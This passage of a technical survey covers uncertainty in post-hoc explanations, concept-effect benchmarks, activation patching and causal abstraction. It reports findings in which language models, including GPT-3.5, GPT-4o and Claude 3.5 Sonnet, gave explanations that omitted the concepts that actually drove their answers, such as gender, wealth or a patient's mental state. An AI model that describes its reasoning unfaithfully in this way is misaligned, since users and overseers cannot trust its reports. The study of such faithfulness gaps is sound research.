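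The prior score doesn't change between runs or with the width of the neighborhood, so it makes the result more repeatable, but it can also make the result consistently wrong. Suppose an analyst takes the prior for A's degree from a conditional Shapley explanation, which gives 0.12, while the new queries give 0. If both count equally, the posterior score is 0.06, which is wrong under either definition.

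A more recent line of work improves the queries instead. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, choose the copies that should reduce uncertainty about the scores the most. They prove that, for Bayesian linear regression, this means picking the copy with the highest value of

π(z) × zᵀVz

The factor zᵀVz is large when the copy involves features whose scores are still uncertain, and π(z) is large when the copy is close to the original input. Focused sampling in BayesLIME leaves out π(z) when it compares new copies, so it can use queries on distant ones. *Select Wisely and Explain* (Saini and Prasad, 2021) introduced an earlier method, UnRAvEL, which also balanced closeness against uncertainty but fitted a Gaussian process to the outputs. With 500 queries on data about criminal defendants, UnRAvEL took 102 seconds per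 explanation, compared with 8 seconds for the 2026 method, EAGLE, and 0.1 seconds for LIME.

The number of queries EAGLE needs grows in proportion to the number of features and to 1/ν², where ν is the acceptable error. The proof assumes that the model's outputs are linear in the features apart from random noise, and that the queries keep providing information about every feature. Few models that need explaining are linear, so the bound roughly indicates how the number of queries grows but does not provide a guarantee for a particular explanation.

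Chugh and colleagues ran each method repeatedly and measured the overlap between the top five features, where 1 means that the runs agree completely. Across six datasets, the average overlap was 0.78 to 0.86 for EAGLE and 0.62 to 0.77 for BayesLIME. BayLIME did about as well as plain LIME. EAGLE also needed 310 to 390 queries to shrink the posterior as much as BayesLIME did with 500. This second result is less impressive because EAGLE chooses its queries to shrink the posterior. The measure of shrinkage also depends only on V, which contains the copies and their weights but none of the model's outputs, so it would be just as good if a linear explanation fitted the model badly.

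### From uncertain weights to uncertain explanations

More queries can't remove the uncertainty that comes from training. Suppose the bank estimated its two scores from 100 applicants with a job, 80 of whom repaid, and 100 without, 20 of whom repaid. With uniform priors, the posterior standard deviation of each repayment rate is about 0.04. The marginal Shapley value of A's job is half the difference between the two rates, so its posterior mean is 0.29, with a 95% credible interval of 0.24 to 0.35. With 10,000 applicants in each group and the same repayment rates, the interval would be 0.29 to 0.31.

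The degree's value is 0 in every case because the bank considered only formulas that leave out the degree. A posterior covers only the models the analyst allowed, so it doesn't reflect the frequent disagreement between different kinds of model.

For a neural network, the unknown parameters are the weights on its connections. The posterior over the weights leads to a distribution over explanations in four steps:

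1. Approximate the posterior over the weights, given the training data.
2. Draw a set of weights from it, which gives one complete network.
3. Compute that network's attribution map for the input.
4. Repeat many times and summarize the maps.

*Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback–Leibler Projections* (Peltola, 2018) presents KL-LIME, a version of LIME that can estimate uncertainty about an explanation. It fits a separate linear model to each sampled network, matching the network's predicted probabilities as closely as possible, and reports the mean and variance of the coefficients. In one example, a network mistook an 8 for a 3. The explanation varied most on the left side of the upper loop, one of the strokes that distinguish the two digits.

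Peltola's network used dropout, which switches off random units, to approximate the posterior. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) starts from an ordinary trained network. The Laplace approximation treats the posterior as a normal distribution centered on the trained weights, with a spread that depends on the curvature of the training loss. If a small change in some weights would greatly increase the loss, the data determine those weights well and the distribution is narrow in that direction. If the loss would barely change, the distribution is wide, up to a limit set by the prior.

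The network in this study identifies 15 kinds of disturbance in electrical voltage. To explain a prediction, the method replaces one cycle of the signal at a time with zeros and maps how far the predicted probability falls. One test signal combined a flicker (a repeated fluctuation) with a sag (a temporary drop). Three networks drawn from the posterior all classified it correctly as "Flicker+Sag", but their maps differed on whether the flicker, the sag or both drove the decision, which a single map would not have revealed.

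The team also derives an error bound. Let g be a numerical summary of a map that never changes by more than the map itself does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of g over S sampled maps differs from its average under the exact posterior by at most

W₁(P, Q) + D × √( ln(2/δ) / (2S) )

D is the largest possible distance between two maps. W₁(P, Q) is the distance between P, the distribution of maps under the exact posterior, and Q, the distribution under the approximation. For the relevance of a single point on a scale from 0 to 1, D is 1, so at 95% probability the second term is 0.14 with 100 samples and 0.014 with 10,000. More samples don't reduce W₁, and calculating it would require the exact distribution that the method is meant to avoid computing.

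Percentile maps are one way to summarize the samples. The 5th-percentile map is high only where nearly all the sampled networks assign high relevance. In tests on 3,000 simulated signals, this map placed 65.6% of its relevance inside the true disturbance, compared with 64.1% for the original network's map. The share rose from 44% to 63% for swells, which are temporary rises in voltage, but fell from 12.5% to 8% for interruptions. On average, the points with the highest relevance also overlapped less with the disturbance than those in the original map. These figures measure whether a map highlights the disturbance, but a network could classify a signal correctly without using that part of it.

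Because the method computes percentiles separately at each point, the resulting map may not match the map from any sampled network. The team therefore also sorted 500 maps of one signal into five clusters. All the networks classified the signal correctly, but the maps in some clusters highlighted the disturbance, while those in others highlighted parts of the signal outside it. This isn't evidence of exactly five different reasons, because the clustering algorithm returns as many groups as the analyst requests and the highlighted area shifted gradually from one cluster to the next.

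A companion paper by Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, combines uncertainty about the weights with the randomness of explanation methods such as LIME:

total variance = variance between networks of their average explanations + average variance between repeated explanations of one network

Running LIME once on each sampled network gives only the total variance in the explanations. To separate the variance between networks from the variance between runs on the same network, an analyst has to run LIME several times on each network. If most of the variance is between networks, more queries won't reduce the total much.

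In the companion paper's tests, averaging the maps of five separately trained networks improved the overlap with the true disturbance from 0.65 to 0.67. The Laplace approximation and dropout made almost no difference. For tree-based models, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) uses intervals to separate robust claims about a feature's importance from fragile ones. It compares the intervals with how much the attributions vary across models retrained on resampled data.

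### Shapley values as random variables

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, so there is no need to sample networks. Because the function f is random, the value function v(S) is random too, and Shapley's formula produces a random attribution for each feature. Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, prove that the attributions for one prediction have a joint normal distribution, and that its mean is the vector of Shapley values for the average function. The usual Shapley axioms hold for every function the process might produce.

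The joint distribution also shows how errors in different attributions are related. In the loan example, the conditional Shapley values for A's degree and job are 0.2 and 0.3 times the difference between the two repayment rates. With 100 applicants in each group, the credible intervals are 0.10 to 0.14 for the degree and 0.14 to 0.21 for the job. If the bank has overestimated the difference, both values are too high by the same proportion, which the two intervals don't show on their own.

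Chau and colleagues also show that the variance of a feature's attribution differs from the feature's share of the prediction's variance. The shares indicate which features make the prediction uncertain. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a lung cancer prediction in which the entry "smoker: yes" had the largest share. An oncologist explained that the model needed data on how much the patient smoked.

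The 2023 method, GP-SHAP, has to estimate conditional averages and takes exponential time to compute exactly. An extension, BayesGP-SHAP, samples sets of features and adds the resulting uncertainty to that of the Gaussian process. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) avoids both estimation and sampling for Gaussian processes that split f into parts for each feature and combination of features. It defines v(S) as the sum of the parts that involve only features in S. The time to compute the exact mean and variance then grows with the square of the number of features.

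The faster method saves time partly by computing a different quantity. Each part averages to zero over each of its features, so leaving a part out has the same effect as drawing the missing features independently of the known ones. The results are therefore close to marginal Shapley values, while the method in the 2023 paper computes conditional ones. For a model that ignores the degree, the faster method would give A's degree a value of 0 instead of 0.12.

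### Choices that more data cannot settle

Suppose an analyst doesn't know the loan formula and estimates v(degree) by fixing A's degree, drawing the job at random and averaging the scores. To keep the example simple, the analyst already knows the other three values of v. The 95% intervals for the degree's Shapley value would typically be:

| Model runs | Marginal: job drawn from everyone | Conditional: job drawn from people with a degree |
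|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.03 to 0.03 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| 10,000 | −0.003 to 0.003 | 0.118 to 0.122 |

Both columns are correct, but their intervals don't overlap even with 100 runs. With more runs, one interval narrows toward 0 and the other toward 0.12. Neither interval reflects the uncertainty of a reader who doesn't know which definition the analyst used.

Reporting both values, with a sentence on what each one means, would be more useful than giving each definition a prior probability of one half and reporting the average of 0.06. The bank's model returns the same scores under both definitions, so no number of runs would change those probabilities. There is also no unknown fact to assign probabilities to, since the two values measure different things.

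Choices about the prior can matter just as much for neural networks. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi compared two standard rules for setting the strength of the prior on the final layer's weights. Both gave an accuracy of 99.3%. The 5th-percentile maps placed 64.8% of their relevance inside the disturbance under one rule and 62.3% under the other. The first figure is slightly higher than that for the original network's maps, and the second is lower. An analyst who tried only one rule could have concluded that the method helps or that it doesn't, depending on the rule.

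The width of the posterior can also need a large correction. In the companion paper, the team multiplied the estimated curvature by 17.5 billion because the sampled networks would otherwise have varied too much. They chose the factor to match the networks' confidence to their accuracy on held-out signals. This is a sensible way to calibrate predictions, but it doesn't establish that the spread of the explanations is right.

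### What a credible interval covers

The 95% probability attached to a credible interval depends on the prior and the statistical model. If the unknown quantity were drawn from that prior and the data from that model, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. More data reduce the influence of the prior but don't correct an error in the statistical model. For example, BayesLIME's intervals narrow around the best linear fit even when no linear explanation describes the machine-learning model well.

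Calibration therefore has to be checked against known answers, and the result applies only to the kind of error the check covers. BayesLIME passed a check on sampling error, while FADO's intervals for causal effects often missed the true values.

Some intervals have guarantees that need no prior. If an analyst draws 100 maps from the same distribution, the value from a further draw at a given point will fall between the 5th and 95th lowest values with a probability of at least 90/101, or about 89%. According to the companion paper, this guarantee applies to the next map from the same sampling procedure, not the map that the exact posterior would give. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) provides intervals with finite-sample guarantees for the contributions of whole types of input. It uses conformal inference, which sets the width of an interval from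 the errors on held-out cases.

None of these guarantees makes an association causal. The bank's 200 records give a 95% credible interval of 0.48 to 0.70 for the difference in repayment rate between people with and without a job. The causal effect of a job is 0.2, far outside that interval. With more records, the interval would narrow around the association, 0.6, leaving the causal effect even further outside it.

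An analyst can include the causal question by treating the causal graph as another unknown. Which graph is correct is a question of fact, unlike the choice between marginal and conditional values. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that degrees lead to jobs and a 30% chance that a hidden common cause explains the correlation. The causal Shapley value of A's degree would be 0.12 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the posterior mean is 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084, which is wrong under both graphs. More records wouldn't change these probabilities, because both graphs fit the records equally well. An experiment that gave degrees to a random group of people and then counted how many found jobs could change them.

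## Intervening on concepts and on a network's internal activity

Suppose applicant B writes the bank a letter instead of filling in a form, and a language model reads the letter and returns a score. The inputs are now words, and no single word corresponds to having a job. B might write "I have been looking for work since March" and mention living on savings two paragraphs later. Deleting "looking" leaves a broken sentence, and the score for a broken sentence is poor evidence of how the model treats unemployed applicants. Single pixels have the same problem, since brightening one changes nothing a person would notice in a photograph.

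Researchers therefore intervene on concepts, such as having a job or the quality of the food described in a restaurant review. They also intervene on the numbers a network computes between input and output.

### The effect of a concept

The causal concept effect of changing a concept C from c to c′ is

CaCE = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ]

where X is the text and f is the model. For a single letter, the individual effect is the score of the letter that the same person would have written if C had been c′, minus the score of the actual letter. The writer's style stays the same, and so does everything else that C doesn't influence.

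Benchmarks differ on whether changing a concept should also change its consequences. If the model applies the bank's formula to the degree and job it finds in each letter, the degree's direct effect is 0. Its total effect is 0.48, because the average score rises from 0.26 to 0.74 when applicants also write about the jobs their degrees lead to.

### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is an early benchmark of concept effects, built from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Paid workers rewrote each review so that only one aspect changed: the food, service, ambiance or noise. For example, a rewrite might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" but keep the description of a rude waiter. Five people then rated each of the resulting 15,089 texts. In 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

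The difference between a model's predictions for the two versions of a review measures the effect of the change. An explanation method has to predict that effect without seeing the rewritten version. Changing the food from bad to good raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average, and raised the predictions of BERT, a small language model trained on the reviews, by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42, so BERT relied on service more than people did.

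The table gives the errors of several methods for explaining BERT. The direction error is 0 when a prediction points the same way as the measured effect and 1 when the two are unrelated. The overall error also depends on the size of the effect.

| Method | How it predicts the effect | Direction error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Difference between two random outputs | 1.00 | 0.94 |
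| Matching | Runs BERT on another real review with the desired aspects | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | Predicts BERT's output from the four aspects | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| INLP | Erases the concept from BERT's internal representation | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | Trains a new version of BERT to ignore the concept | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | Takes the gradient in a direction linked to the concept | 1.00 | 0.82 |
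| ConceptSHAP | Computes Shapley values for such directions | 1.11 | 1.25 |

Matching was meant as a simple baseline, but it did about as well as or better than most of the other methods. The comparison puts TCAV and ConceptSHAP at a disadvantage. Their directions separate reviews that mention an aspect from reviews that don't, and neither method is given information about whether the food should get better or worse. Abraham and colleagues also had to adapt both methods, which originally summarized a whole dataset, to predict effects for individual reviews. The results show that their scores are poor estimates of this effect, which a user might otherwise assume they measure.

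### Counterfactuals from a known causal model

Human editors can only guess how a reviewer would have written about a different meal. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this guesswork by generating the texts from a structural causal model. One of its three datasets contains job applicants' personal statements. In that dataset's causal graph, gender affects an applicant's quality only through other features, such as education and work experience. The language model GPT-4o turns each set of feature values into a statement, using a given template and a given persona with hobbies and motivations.

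To create a counterfactual, the program changes one concept and recalculates its consequences with the same background variables, so the benchmark measures total effects. GPT-4o then writes the statement again with the same template and persona, and with random word choice turned off so that chance differences in wording can't affect the comparison. The counterfactuals are exact for this artificial process, but not for real applicants.

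Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five language models. Besides the error, they measured how often a method correctly ranked two changes by how much each would raise the probability of a given answer. Random guesses would be right about half the time.

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a model trained on the same task | 0.34 | 74% |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 69% |
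| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 49% |
| Erasing the concept (one dataset only) | 0.65 | 46% |

Counterfactuals written by a language model had beaten matching on the older benchmark of restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because language models are good at imitating how people edit short texts, which that benchmark rewarded. But the new benchmark may favor matching, because the matched texts come from the same generator as the correct answers. Even the best method had an error of 0.48 when explaining GPT-4o, compared with 0.16 for DeBERTa, a smaller model trained on the data.

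The benchmark also measures how much each model relies on a concept. In a dataset about violence against nurses, gender had a true effect of 1.27 on the outcome. Its effect on predictions was 1.31 for Qwen-2.5, which the researchers had trained on the data, but only 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for Llama-3.1, which they had not. The researchers attribute such low figures to safety training that discourages the use of demographic information. A simpler possible explanation is that these two models had not learned the dataset's patterns because they were never trained on it.

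### Concepts a model cites and concepts that change its answer

Language models can also explain their own answers in words. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

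Matton and colleagues compare two numbers for each concept in a question. The first is its causal effect, the average over alternative values of

KL( answers after the change ‖ answers before the change )

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is 0 if they are identical. In the nursing example, the probability of choosing the first candidate rises from 0.26 to 0.70, so the effect of gender is

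0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) = 0.42

The second number is the share of explanations that cite the concept as a reason, which is 0 for gender. The model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation between the two numbers across all the question's concepts.

To estimate these quantities, another language model lists the concepts and writes the altered questions. The model under test then answers each version 50 times. With so few answers, an option whose true probability is 10% could easily come up 4% or 16% of the time. Since a KL divergence can't be negative, this noise makes changes with no effect look influential.

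A Bayesian hierarchical model reduces the noise by combining information across questions. It fits a regression for how each change affects the answers, with a shared prior on the size of the effects for all concepts in the same category, such as social identity. If identity matters in most questions, the estimated size of its effect in a question with unclear data moves toward the typical size, though the direction can still differ between questions. A second hierarchical regression estimates the correlations, because a single question often has too few concepts for a reliable figure.

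The team tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets contain 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Faithfulness, social bias | Faithfulness, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

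Matton and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, gave the most faithful explanations. The intervals overlap so much that this ranking is uncertain, and all three models are now several generations old.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and its explanations cited what the men were doing. But changing what they were doing had an effect of only 0.03, while changing their wealth had an effect of 0.64. When their wealth was left out, GPT-4o often chose the man who was asking for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered a cautious answer, but GPT-4o never gave this as a reason. In a medical question, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They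 almost always cited the vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

A correlation can mislead when a model barely responds to any of the concepts. In the bake sale question, all three concepts had an effect of 0.03 on Claude, so its explanations had almost no difference to reflect, and its score of 0.45 means little. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated. If a letter mentions both a job and a monthly salary, removing either one may not change the prediction, because the other still shows that the applicant works. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts at once.

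### Replacing a value inside the network

Concept effects show what a model responds to, but not which parts of the network produce the response. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. Activation patching replaces some of these numbers and measures the change in output.

A standard example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with "Mary". An analyst can test one component, such as an attention head, which moves information between words:

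1. Run the model on the sentence and record its preference for "Mary" over "John".
2. Run it on a version with different names and save the component's activation.
3. Run it on the first sentence again, but insert the saved activation.
4. Compare the model's preference for "Mary" with the result of step 1.

If a is the original activation, a + δ the inserted one and M the measure of the output, the effect is

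Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Here the network's own connections serve as the causal graph, so the analyst doesn't have to assume one. The inserted activation is also one that the network produces for some input, but it may never occur together with the other activations. Critics raise the same objection to marginal Shapley values.

### Estimating the change from a gradient

Exact patching takes a separate run for every component, and a large model has far too many. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

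estimated Δ = δ · ∂M/∂a

This is a first-order approximation, meaning that it treats M as a straight line from a to a + δ. It goes wrong when the function flattens out. Suppose the output is

M(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−a)

and the analyst replaces a = 5 with a = 0. The output falls from 0.993 to 0.5, a change of −0.493. But at a = 5 the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.0066, so attribution patching gives −5 × 0.0066 = −0.033. An analyst who started at 0 and moved to 5 would make the opposite mistake, because the slope there is 0.25 and the estimate would be 1.25 instead of 0.493.

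| Method, for a change from 5 to 0 | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | −0.493 |
| Attribution patching | −0.033 |
| Second-order correction | −0.115 |
| Second-order correction in five steps | −0.489 |
| Average of five gradients along the way | −0.494 |

The last row applies integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path, to an internal value. The second-order correction, from *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), adds ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate, where H contains the second derivatives of M, which describe how the slope changes. One step isn't enough here because the curvature also changes a lot between 5 and 0.

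*AtP* (2024) identifies two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. The first is that attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the others, flatten out near 0 and 1 like the function above. The paper's fix is to recalculate these weights exactly and use gradients only for the later steps. The second is that a component's positive and negative effects can nearly cancel in the gradient. Randomly leaving out parts of the gradient calculation makes such components easier to find.

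Integrated-gradient variants can average gradients along a path that blends the two activations directly, or along one that blends the two inputs and lets the network compute the activations. *Beyond Patching* (2026) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describe the second method, which takes fewer runs. The second method's scores may differ from those of exact patching, because the activations for a blended input may not lie on a straight line between the original two. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) finds that five steps are enough to identify the parts of a network that reproduce a behavior, even though the scores are not accurate estimates of the patching effects.

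### How the estimates compare

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods by how well they find circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that should still produce a behavior when an analyst patches everything outside it. For each method, the team built circuits of several sizes from the connections that method ranked highest, then measured how closely the circuits matched the full model. A score of 0 means a perfect match at every size.

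| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too costly |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

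Blending the inputs did best on average, although plain attribution patching was often close. Exact patching sometimes did far worse than the methods meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests connections one at a time, and removing many together can have a different effect than the separate tests would suggest. The benchmark therefore measures how useful a ranking is for building circuits, but it is weak evidence of how accurately a method estimates each effect.

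Teams in a follow-up competition improved some of the scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team averaged several methods and cut the multiple-choice score for Qwen-2.5 to 0.04. Another team resampled the data and discarded connections whose effect kept changing sign. This worked well on most tasks, but did worse than plain attribution patching on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09.

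Zhang and Wang measured the accuracy of the estimates by comparing them with the results of exact patching for the five components with the largest effects. They expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
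| Llama-3.1 8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemma-2 2B, facts | 52% | 43% | 41% | 41% |

In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th. In Pythia, a single correction step made the estimates much worse because the two activations were too far apart.

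The error of integrated gradients along a direct path between two activations should shrink toward zero as the number of steps grows. For Pythia, the error was still about 19% with 40 steps, so something other than the function's curvature probably contributes to the measured error.

Zhang and Wang also suggest using the size of the second-order correction relative to the original estimate as a warning sign. In the example above, this ratio is 0.082 / 0.033 = 2.5, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia, the threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off, so it is better suited to choosing which components to test exactly than to rejecting results.

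Attribution patching can fail almost completely in other kinds of model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested models that control robots from camera images and written commands. In one of them, π0.5, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of only 0.09 with the exact effects. For changes to directions in the commands, it predicted the largest positive effect, while exact patching gave a negative one.

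### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about what a network's components compute, which a list of important components doesn't explain. It does this by comparing the network with a simple algorithm. The algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network if intervening on one of its variables has the same effect as intervening on the matching activations.

Mueller and colleagues use the example of adding two-digit numbers by carrying the one. For 17 + 25, the algorithm carries a 1 and returns 42. For 30 + 47, it carries a 0. If the analyst runs the algorithm on 17 + 25 but inserts the carry from 30 + 47, the algorithm returns 32. The analyst then runs the network on 17 + 25 and inserts the activations that supposedly represent the carry, taken from its run on 30 + 47. If the network also returns 32, the test supports the hypothesis.

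A method called distributed alignment search finds the matching activations by learning directions that make as many of these tests as possible succeed. In the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, 65% of the tests for the carry succeeded. For a variable that stores the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the figure was 84%.

Learning the directions makes an intervention more likely to succeed, but it also makes that success harder to interpret. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows how a learned direction can act through routes in the network that ordinary patching barely uses. An attention weight of 0.01 becomes large only if the score behind it rises by about ln(1 / 0.01) = 4.6. A learned direction can cause this change where swapping in a whole activation from another input doesn't, so it may have a large effect through a connection that was nearly inactive before.

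### Several explanations that pass the same tests

An algorithm can pass every test without being the only one that fits. For example, the function XOR returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute "A or B" and "A and B" and check that only the first holds. Or it could compute "A but not B" and "B but not A" and check whether either holds. Both methods give the right output through different intermediate steps.

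Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR. With two hidden layers of three neurons, it was small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behavior perfectly, each with an average of 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons. They then tested two candidate algorithms by intervention. Both passed perfectly, and together they matched the network's activations in 159 ways.

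The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could be less severe in practice. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to recognize handwritten digits.

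*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the analyst may use arbitrarily complicated functions to translate between them. The translation can then perform the computation that the analyst attributes to the network. Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear translations, which assumes that networks store information linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers had found non-linear representations in small networks but knew of none in a pretrained large language model.

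*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation. Any of the explanations that pass will do for someone who only wants to predict or control the network, but someone who wants to know which steps it actually follows needs a further reason to prefer one of them.

### From reading sentiment to changing it

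Joshi and colleagues propose that evidence at one of the three levels of causal question doesn't justify a claim about the inside of a network at the next level. Suppose a language model predicts star ratings from reviews, and an analyst suspects that a certain layer represents sentiment.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't yet support |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier can read a review's sentiment from the layer's activations | The activations are associated with sentiment | The model uses them to predict ratings |
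| Changing the activations changes the average rating | This intervention affects ratings for reviews like those tested | A particular review would have received a different rating |
| Rerunning one review with changed activations gives a different rating | This change would have altered the rating of this review | The same change would alter the ratings of other reviews |

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They judged the strength of a claim partly from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure doesn't mean half the findings are wrong.

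Even if patching a set of components changes the output, other components might have the same effect, and the network might still produce the behavior without the first set. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to call the set "the mechanism" based on patching alone. Testing whether the network needs these components takes a separate experiment that removes them and checks whether the behavior survives.

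Even rerunning the same review with changed activations doesn't show what those activations represent. If every positive review in the data is about food and every negative one is about service, a direction that separates them may represent sentiment, topic or a mixture of both. Patching along that direction could change the rating in every test without showing which of these it represents. Reviews that praise the service or criticize the food would help to distinguish sentiment from topic.
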